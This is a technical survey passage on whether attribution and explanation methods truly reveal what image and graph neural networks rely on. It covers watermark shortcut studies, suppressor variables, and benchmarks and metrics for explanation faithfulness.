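Attributions can help confirm that a model relies on a confounded feature, but a high score isn't enough to establish it, because the methods also give high scores to features that carry no information about the label and to eye-catching parts of an image that the network had no reason to learn.

A feature is confounded when it shares a cause with the label. Suppose one photographer takes most of the horse pictures in a dataset and watermarks all of them. The photographer is the common cause, and a classifier can recognise many horse pictures by the watermark alone. Researchers call this a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test data often contain the same correlation, so test accuracy may not reveal the shortcut. For example,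 MixMotif's biased network was almost perfect on graphs with the same bias.

In a well-known 2019 case, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a watermark like this with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output score back through its layers to the pixels. Many people now expect attribution methods to find shortcuts.

### Useful features that carry no information about the label

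A suppressor tells us nothing about the label by itself, but it helps a model remove noise from another feature. Breakfast had this role in Martin and Haufe's diabetes example. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simpler example, which goes back to a 2014 paper by Haufe and others:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

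Suppose the label is the signal, and the signal and noise are independent and each equally likely to be 1 or −1. A model that uses only x₂ does no better than chance. A model that uses only x₁ is right 75 per cent of the time, because x₁ is 0 in half of all cases and is then equally consistent with either label. The model f = x₁ − x₂ is always right, and its weights on x₁ and x₂ are equal in size.

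The weight on x₂ accurately describes the model, but it is a false positive if read as evidence that x₂ is related to the label. When the signal is 1 and the noise is −1, x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 and f = 1. Replacing x₂ with its average, 0, would change the output to 0. The marginal Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the suppressor receives the entire attribution. Conditional averaging gives each feature one half.

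*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relation to the label. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues even question whether a model like f "uses" x₂ at all. It does, because entering a new value for x₂ alone changes the output. The output would stay the same if the noise itself changed from −1 to 1, but that change in the world would reach both inputs, raising x₁ to 2 and x₂ to 1.

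Haufe and colleagues have a stronger case when they warn about how people use such scores. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will correct for age, so age gets a high score. A doctor might then reject the model because age has nothing to do with the disease, or an auditor might conclude that it has an age bias, even though the correction makes it more accurate. Haufe and colleagues list many methods that assign importance to suppressors like age, including LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LRP.

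Removal tests credit them too, because deleting x₂ makes the model less accurate. The "pattern", by contrast, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which in the example gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. For the model f = x₁, which doesn't use x₂, the scores are 2 and 1. Of these two models, x₂ gets a nonzero score only for the one that doesn't use it, so the pattern isn't faithful to the model, though it can help someone studying the label.

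### The watermark study

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attributions reflect a feature's link to the label. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the class-linked version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each did, and in the third, none did. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the networks' AUROC for telling dogs from cats, where guessing would give 0.5.

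| Watermarks in training | Tested on class-linked | Tested on balanced | Tested on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row is good evidence that the class-linked networks used the watermark, because they did best where the watermark was linked to the class and much worse where it wasn't.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to test pictures with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of a watermark pixel by the average for the whole picture. If attributions showed what the networks had learned, this ratio should have been much higher for the class-linked networks. These are the averages for cat pictures with a watermark.

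| Method | Class-linked training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

On the same pictures without a watermark, the ratio was close to 1. The watermark stood out in every case, and most of all for the networks trained without watermarks. A user who took a high score as a sign of a shortcut would suspect the wrong networks. Across all the test pictures, the presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio. Whether the training watermarks were class-linked or balanced explained only 2 or 3 per cent.

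Clark and colleagues conclude that importance mostly follows salience, or how much a part of an image stands out, regardless of what the network has learned. An edge-detection filter, which uses no network, gave a ratio of 1.79 on the same cat pictures.

They also reversed the colour code, so that bright pixels had low values, and retrained the networks. Accuracy barely changed, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. The choice of baseline probably explains part of this. Gradient SHAP and Integrated Gradients multiply a pixel's difference from a baseline by a gradient, so with an all-zero baseline, a pixel near zero receives almost no attribution however much the network depends on it. Using the same picture without its watermark as the baseline would test the watermark's effect more directly.

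In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues linked the lightness of whole pictures to their class, animal or vehicle. The AUROC of networks trained with this link fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data. Most methods again gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures, regardless of training. Deconvolution, however, gave lightness extra importance in altered pictures only when training had linked lightness to the class.

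### How far does the watermark result reach?

Clark and colleagues used the absolute value of every attribution score, which discards its direction. If half of the watermark's pixels each added 2 to the "dog" score and the other half each subtracted 2, the watermark would have no net effect, but its average importance would still be 2. In a class-linked network, the watermark should raise the "dog" score overall, so summing the signed attributions might have separated the networks better.

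An attribution that highlights an uninformative watermark can also be faithful. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 on balanced ones, so the unfamiliar watermarks changed some of their predictions. They scored 0.85 when most watermarks were on dogs, which suggests that a watermark tended to make them predict "cat". An attribution that highlighted the watermark may therefore have been faithful to the network, even though nothing in training had made the watermark useful. To find out, we would need to compare the importance it assigned to the watermark in each picture with how much adding the watermark changed the prediction.

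The study also used one simple type of network and default settings, and it left out methods that cover parts of a picture and rerun the network. Still, its main result is a serious problem for anyone who uses heatmaps from these five methods to look for shortcuts.

### When the user doesn't know what to look for

A developer usually has no list of possible shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, had already studied this harder case. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images in one class.

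They first checked by intervention whether each network relied on the added signal. They took pictures that the network had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how often the prediction switched to the class linked with it. A network counted as "spurious" if the prediction switched more than 85 per cent of the time and as "normal" if it switched less than 10 per cent.

They then compared attribution maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The table shows results for hand X-rays with a hospital tag.

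| Maps compared | Desired score | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | High | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious against normal network, untagged images | Low | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Spurious against normal network, tagged images | Low | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | Low | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

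The methods highlighted the tag when a network relied on it, but they also highlighted it for normal networks. On the dog pictures, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on a blurred background.

On untagged images, the scores of 0.35 and 0.37 indicate weak similarity on Adebayo and colleagues' scale, so the maps did differ between the two networks. Their conclusion that a user would still miss the problem is reasonable, because a user normally has only one network and nothing to compare it with.

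They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among people who had heard nothing about shortcuts, the median rating for a spurious network was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. So explanations may have made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. Among people who knew about the possible shortcuts, the median was 2 only for those using TCAV, the concept-based method, and was still 3 for those using SmoothGrad heatmaps.

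Adebayo and colleagues still advise using attribution to confirm a suspicion that a model relies on a visible signal, on images that contain the signal and for the class linked to it.

### What later studies added

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero et al., 2022) challenges the use of SSIM. In one test, a perfect explainer scored 1.000 for finding a known signal, while heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965. The paper replaces SSIM with a classifier that learns to tell from an explanation whether the network behind it is spurious, using explanations from 140 networks for training and 60 others for testing.

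Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time on one dataset of simple shapes and at least 98 per cent of the time on another. On the second dataset, it succeeded even with images that didn't contain the signal and came from unrelated classes, where people could see nothing wrong. Heatmaps can therefore contain information about shortcuts that people don't notice. But the classifier had learned from networks trained with the same signal, so an auditor could build one only if they already knew about the signal.

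Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) obtained better results with heatmaps that people can read in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and added either a tag, bright vertical lines or a dark obstruction to some of the positive images. They scored explanations only on images where adding or removing this artefact changed the prediction, so they knew it mattered. The score was the share of the artefact's pixels that ranked in the top 10 per cent by importance.

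SHAP did very well on tags but poorly on the vertical lines. The version of SHAP tested scores whole patches of an image, and a small tag fits inside a patch. Guided Backprop scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the artefact. This may explain why it seemed so good at finding known tags in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. In those tests, it also raised the most false alarms on the hand X-rays.

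Other researchers check whether attributions change as a shortcut becomes more common in the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to a growing share of training images and found that more of the most important pixels in its maps fell inside the patch as that share grew. The patch's salience alone wouldn't explain this increase if the patch looked the same in the test images throughout.

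Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, turn such comparisons into an audit called OSCAR. Suppose we suspect that a network judges whether people are blond partly by their gender. The audit has three steps:

1. Train a baseline network on data in which gender and hair colour are roughly unrelated, and another network to predict gender.
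2. Rank the regions of each test image by importance for all three networks, and take each region's median rank.
3. Remove from the suspect network's ranking, and from the gender network's, whatever the baseline ranking predicts. Then correlate what is left.

A high correlation means the suspect network gives extra importance to regions that reveal gender. Achara and colleagues trained networks on portraits in which nearly all the blond people were women and nearly all the others were men. They did the same with sex and disease in chest X-rays. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As they made the training data more balanced, the correlations fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the portraits.

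This is a success for attribution. The audit compares three networks using the same images and the same explainer, so much of the effect of salience should cancel out. It also worked better than checking whether a network's internal features contain the attribute. A simple classifier could predict gender from the features of the balanced portrait network almost as well as from those of the biased one (AUC 0.97 and 0.98), although the balanced network depended on gender much less. But OSCAR requires labels for the suspected attribute, so it can't find a shortcut that nobody has thought of. It also requires enough data to train a balanced network.

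### Checking a suspected shortcut

When an attribution highlights a feature, that is a reason to test whether the model relies on it. The simplest test is to add or remove the feature and see whether the prediction changes, as Adebayo and colleagues did before they tested any explainer. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups attribution maps to find regions that recur across images, then intervenes on those regions in the trained model.

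Changing a suppressor can also change the prediction, so the developer should check whether the feature is associated with the label in the training data. Of the two watermarks, only the class-linked one was. The developer should check this before attempting a repair, because forcing a network to ignore a suppressor may only make it less accurate.

A feature that passes both checks may still be legitimate. An enlarged heart and a hospital tag can each change a network's diagnosis and be associated with the disease in the records. It takes medical knowledge to recognise that only the heart is a sign of illness.

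## How can faithfulness be tested when the true rationale is unknown?

When nobody knows a network's true rationale, researchers have to compare an explanation with something they can measure, such as the rule that produced the labels or the network's response to altered inputs. These comparisons catch some false explanations, but an explanation can pass any one of them and still be wrong about the network.

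### Planted patterns

Many benchmarks use artificial graphs with a planted motif and count the motif as the correct explanation. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a program that generates such graphs and their correct explanations. For each node, the program marks every motif node that could affect the prediction of a network with a given number of layers. The program doesn't use the network's weights, so two networks that had learned different rules would get the same "correct" explanation.

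Even a very accurate network may have learned a looser rule than the intended one. *GNNInterpreter* examined a network that recognised several motifs with 99.64 per cent accuracy. One of these motifs has four nodes that all connect to each other. The paper worked out a looser rule that this motif and seven other patterns satisfy, and the network was highly likely to misclassify graphs containing those seven patterns. As with the house motif and its roof, a benchmark could then penalise a faithful explanation for leaving out part of the motif.

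Removal tests don't fully avoid this problem, because researchers have validated them against official explanations. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* justified its necessity and sufficiency scores by showing that they correlated with accuracy against the official explanations on three datasets. If the networks relied on something else, this correlation isn't evidence of faithfulness.

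*Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) calls the recovery of a planted pattern "plausibility", which is a better name for it. In its tests, Integrated Gradients had an AUROC of 0.88 on one artificial dataset and 0.22, well below chance, on another. The low score could mean that the explainer failed or that the network relied on nodes outside the pattern, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

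### B-XAIC: simple rules on real molecules

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, try to narrow this gap with rules so simple that a network should learn them. They labelled 50,000 molecules from a public database of drug-like compounds for seven tasks. Three tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus and halogens. Two are to detect indole (a pair of joined rings with one nitrogen) and any of the 480 PAINS patterns, which cause false alarms in drug screening. The last two are to detect whether a molecule has more than four rings and whether it has a ring of more than six atoms.

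The benchmark scores an explainer by its AUROC for finding the pattern in molecules that contain it. In molecules without the pattern, no atom should stand out, so an explanation scores 1 if none of its importance scores is a statistical outlier and 0 otherwise. The table gives average scores for atoms, with a GIN as the model.

| Explainer | Pattern present | Pattern absent |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 0.87 | 0.41 |
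| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |

The gradient methods were best at finding patterns, but they often highlighted atoms in molecules that had no pattern. Scores for bonds were lower. PGExplainer scored highest at finding the right bonds, at 0.72, but only 0.02 on molecules without the pattern.

These results are poor for such simple rules, provided that the network used the rules. To check, Proszewska and colleagues replaced the pattern's atoms with carbon. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 99.8 to 0 per cent for boron, from 99.3 to 8.6 for indole and from 94.0 to 39.6 for PAINS. This is strong evidence that the network needed the boron atoms. The evidence is weaker for indole, because eight of its nine atoms are already carbon and the swap changes only the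 nitrogen. A network that detected the nitrogen and a few of its neighbours would fail in the same way.

This check did not cover the two ring tasks, which were among the hardest for the explainers. On the large-ring task, the network's F1 score was 93 per cent when weighted by class size but 70 per cent when both classes counted equally, so some of the explainers' low scores there may result from the network's errors.

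The scores for absent patterns have a different weakness, which is that they can penalise faithful explanations. Proszewska and colleagues observe that a network's output can be more sensitive to some atoms than to others even when no pattern is present, but they count uneven explanations of such molecules as errors. If a network that detects halogens responds more to sulphur than to carbon, a faithful explainer should show this. An explainer that assigned every atom the same importance would receive a perfect score without running the network.

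### What removal tests average over

When no rule is available, we can change the input and run the network again. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that the common metrics for this share one form. For an explanation R of a graph G,

Suf(R) = average of Δ(G, G′) over changes outside R

Nec(R) = average of Δ(G, G′) over changes inside R,

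where G′ is the changed graph and Δ measures how much the output moves. Like Fid₋ and Fid₊, Suf should be low and Nec high. The metrics differ in how they define Δ and in which changes they allow. Besides full and random deletion, for example, one metric only sets the features of the irrelevant nodes to zero.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some networks and graphs, choosing different changes to make to the graph can move a score across its entire range. Their experiment found a smaller effect in two networks, GSAT and LECI. When the test only deleted edges, GSAT scored 84 out of 100 for sufficiency and LECI scored 82. When the test also swapped in surroundings from other graphs, GSAT scored 78 and LECI scored 81. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the proof is better evidence that the choice of changes matters than the change in ranking is.

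In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) point out that "deleting an edge" can mean removing it from the graph or keeping it and blocking its message. Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours. Removing two of the edges raises the weight of the third message from 1/3 to 1, while blocking two of the messages leaves it at 1/3. Removal measures how the network treats a graph without those edges, and blocking measures what the messages contributed in the original graph.

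Di Mauro and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to build one ranking of edges for each kind of removal, then scored each ranking under both kinds. In 9 of 11 combinations of dataset and network, each ranking scored better under the kind of removal used to build it. With GINs, which add up messages without averaging, the two kinds of removal gave the same results, as theory predicts. A comparison of explainers can therefore favour whichever one uses the same kind of removal as the test.

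Necessity scores can also fail to penalise explanations padded with irrelevant parts. Suppose a network needs two bonds, and one explanation names only those two while another adds eight irrelevant ones. Deleting everything named has the same effect in both cases, so both explanations get the same score. Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges instead. Deleting one named bond at random always removes a needed bond from the short explanation, but does so only 20 per cent of the time for the padded one. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30 per cent of edges to the top 90 per cent, the score from their method fell from 54 to 34, while the robust version of Fid₊ rose from 18 to 21. Deleting a small fixed number of edges can still miss causes that have a backup.

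### Why perfect faithfulness can be uninformative

Azzolin and colleagues define an explanation as strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. They prove that for an injective graph neural network, which never gives different graphs the same internal representation, only the whole graph meets this standard. When such a network classifies a single node, the only strictly faithful explanation is everything the network can reach from that node.

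In an injective network, deleting any bond changes the output, even if the probability only moves from 0.9000 to 0.8999, so an explanation that omits a bond is not strictly sufficient. The only strictly sufficient explanation is the whole graph. But that explanation is the same for every injective network, whatever its weights, so we learn nothing about a particular network from it. This result counts every change in probability and may not hold if only changes of label matter. A useful explanation has to ignore small effects, and someone has to choose the threshold below which an effect is ignored.

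Faithfulness is also connected to how well a network generalises to new kinds of data. Some networks are designed to generalise by selecting the part of a graph that determines the label in every setting and predicting from that part. Azzolin and colleagues prove that selecting the right part isn't enough if the rest of the graph can still influence the output, because unfamiliar surroundings can then change the prediction.

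Across three such networks and three datasets, a combined measure of faithfulness and correct selection had a correlation of −0.83 with the gap in average confidence between familiar and new data. This correlation is based on only about nine points. Because the measure combines two properties, we also can't tell how much of the correlation comes from faithfulness. If a network relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation of it gives no reason to expect good generalisation.

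### Explanations that hide the real reason

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* tests the metrics themselves, using explanations already known to be false. These come from self-interpretable GNNs, which consist of an extractor e that chooses the subgraph and a classifier g that sees nothing else:

f(G) = g(e(G)).

This design does not guarantee faithfulness, because the extractor sees the whole graph and can pass the answer to the classifier in code. In the paper's example, each graph has some red and blue nodes and is positive if it has more blue nodes than red. It also has exactly one green and one violet node, which don't affect the label. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then returns the violet node for a positive graph and the green node for a negative one, so the classifier only has to recognise the colour. The network classifies every graph correctly,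 but its explanations never include the red and blue nodes that determine the label.

The paper proves that five existing designs can reach the best possible accuracy in this way. Three kinds of network were then deliberately trained to give such explanations, pointing, for example, to background pixels in images of digits or to punctuation in film reviews. Accuracy mostly stayed close to normal. The table shows the percentage of these false explanations that each metric rejected, as a range across the three kinds of network.

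| Metric | Coloured nodes | Digits | MUTAG | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid₋ (keep only the explanation) | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Fid₊ (delete the explanation) | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Delete random edges outside it | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swap its surroundings | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| EST, the proposed test | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

The coloured nodes show why the older metrics fail. Deleting edges doesn't change the number of red or blue nodes. Keeping only the green node leaves no red or blue nodes, so their counts tie. The extractor treats this tie as negative and returns the green node again.

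*How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024) introduces another metric, counterfactual fidelity, which replaces the weights in the explanation with random ones and measures how much the prediction changes. The metric rejected between 5 and 50 per cent of the false explanations on the coloured nodes. A large change does not prove faithfulness here, because the classifier does respond to the code.

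The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) keeps the explanation R, deletes any part of the rest and looks for the largest change in the output:

EST(R, G) = max d(g(e(G)), g(e(G′))) over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G,

where d is a measure of distance. Take a graph with three red nodes and two blue ones, for which the explanation is the green node. If we delete two red nodes, blue outnumbers red and the prediction changes, although the green node is still there. EST therefore rejects the explanation.

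In practice, EST tries only 50 reduced graphs for each explanation, which is one reason it missed about half of the false explanations on two datasets. It can also reject a faithful explanation when a reduced graph is so unfamiliar that the network's output is unreliable. The paper presents these false alarms as an acceptable trade-off for catching more false explanations. However, the test doesn't detect explanations padded with irrelevant parts, and an explanation consisting of the whole graph always passes because there is nothing outside it to delete. An ordinary GSAT trained on film reviews returned whole graphs, and EST rejected none of them.

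False explanations also appeared in networks that the researchers had tuned to give short explanations but had not deliberately trained to give false ones. One network, SMGNN, highlighted the green and violet nodes while classifying 98.9 per cent of the coloured graphs correctly. On the digits, it highlighted background pixels while classifying 87 per cent correctly, but GSAT correctly picked out the digits.

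### What carries over to post-hoc explainers

A post-hoc explanation plays no part in the prediction, so the network can't use it as a code and the paper's proof doesn't apply. But the metrics can still fail in the same way. Suppose an ordinary network f predicts "positive" when blue nodes outnumber red ones, and an explainer returns the green node for every negative graph. Given only the green node, f also predicts "negative", so the explanation passes a sufficiency test even though f ignores green nodes.

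EST can detect this if we replace g(e(·)) with f(·), which only requires running the network. Passing the test still wouldn't identify a unique rationale. In a graph with five red nodes and two blue ones, any of the ten pairs of red nodes passes, because blue can't outnumber red while both nodes in the pair remain.

Before relying on a metric, researchers can also test it as the paper does, by applying it to explanations they know to be false and counting how many it rejects.

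### Scoring explanations by generalisation

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use explanations to train new networks. If an explanation identifies what really causes the label, a network that follows it should do better on unfamiliar data. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Divide a dataset into four parts by a property such as molecular weight, and train a network on one part.
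2. Run the explainer, keep the top 30 per cent of nodes in each graph, and find the connected pattern that appears most often among them.
3. Mark every occurrence of this pattern, and train a new network with a penalty for being sensitive to unmarked nodes.
4. Test the new network on the other parts of the dataset.

The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) of an explainer E is the relative improvement over a network trained without guidance:

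EGS(E) = (P_E − P₀)/P₀ × 100%,

where P_E and P₀ are the accuracies of the guided and unguided networks on the unfamiliar data, with both classes counting equally.

Zhang and colleagues made 56 training sets from two artificial and two molecular datasets. They trained four types of GNN five times on each set under each of ten guidance conditions (no guidance, the official explanations and eight explainers), for a total of 11,200 networks. The main results are for one type of GNN, and in these, guidance from the official explanations improved accuracy in all 32 comparisons, by 0.01 to 10.58 per cent. With another type, it reduced accuracy in two comparisons on one molecular dataset.

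Each of these numbers is the highest of three results, because Zhang and colleagues report the maximum over the remaining parts of the dataset. If guidance had no effect and the three results were independent, the highest would still be positive seven times out of eight. Chance alone would rarely make all 32 positive, but taking the maximum makes the gains look larger than they are.

On MUTAG, most explainers scored above zero but well below the official explanations, and Input×Gradient scored below zero in two of four comparisons. On the artificial dataset with triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero. Their most common pattern was a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in these graphs, so step 3 marked every node and the penalty had no effect. These zeros come from the procedure and don't mean that the explanations were useless. Because EGS reduces an explainer's output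 to one pattern, it also can't assess the explanation of a single prediction.

A more basic problem is that EGS tests for causes in the data, so a faithful explanation of a biased network would score badly. Suppose the motif determines a graph's label, but a network has learned to classify graphs by their base, as in a biased version of MixMotif. An unguided network is 80 per cent accurate on graphs with new combinations of motif and base. A faithful explainer marks the base, and a network guided by that explanation is 60 per cent accurate, for an EGS of −25 per cent. An explainer that ignored the biased network and always marked the motif might raise accuracy to 88 per cent, for an EGS of +10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues aim to find the causes behind the data, and EGS is a reasonable test of that, but using it to choose an explainer for auditing a network would be a mistake.

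### A faithful explanation of a reliable model

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model, meaning one whose predictions match what happens, doesn't justify a claim about how the phenomenon being modeled works.

One of their examples comes from a 2021 study of networks that detected a viral infection in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the markers that distinguish the left side of the body from the right. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the maps had correctly identified a feature the networks relied on. But the markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost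 about half their performance at new hospitals.

A harder case is a shortcut that works everywhere. Suppose sick patients always lie in a different position from healthy ones. A network that uses position and one that uses the lungs would make the same predictions on every image anyone could collect, so testing at more hospitals wouldn't distinguish them. Someone would have to edit an image to show a sick patient in a healthy patient's position, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either test requires knowledge that isn't in the model or its explanation.

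Finally, Oh and Jin imagine a model that agrees with the phenomenon on every input but could still compute its answers by a different internal process. A faithful description of that process might then be false of the world. The argument is right about internal mechanisms, but it goes too far if it also covers which inputs matter. If the model still predicted the real outcome when an experimenter set the inputs, any input change that altered its output would also alter the real outcome. But ordinary validation data can't establish that the model would be right under those conditions, so scientists still need outside evidence before they treat an explanation as a discovery.

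### Tests and their known failures

| Test | What it checks | Known failures |
|---|---|---|
| Known patterns, as in B-XAIC | Whether the explanation matches the rule behind the labels | The network may use part of the pattern, or something else |
| Full removal (Fid₊ and Fid₋) | What happens when we delete the explanation, or keep nothing else | Unfamiliar inputs; backup causes; Fid₊ ignores padding |
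| Random partial removal | The average effect of small deletions | Backup causes; ignores padding unless the number of deletions is fixed |
| Retraining without the explanation | Whether the remaining input holds the same information about the label | Tests a different network; the masks can reveal the class |
| EST | The largest change from deletions outside the explanation | False alarms on unfamiliar graphs; accepts padding; may miss the decisive deletion |
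| Repeated runs | Whether the explainer is consistent | An explainer that always gives the same answer passes |
| EGS | Whether the explainer's most common pattern helps new networks on unfamiliar data | Penalises faithful accounts of biased networks; very common patterns score zero |
| Validation on new data | Whether the model's predictions are reliable | Doesn't test the explanation; misses shortcuts that work everywhere |
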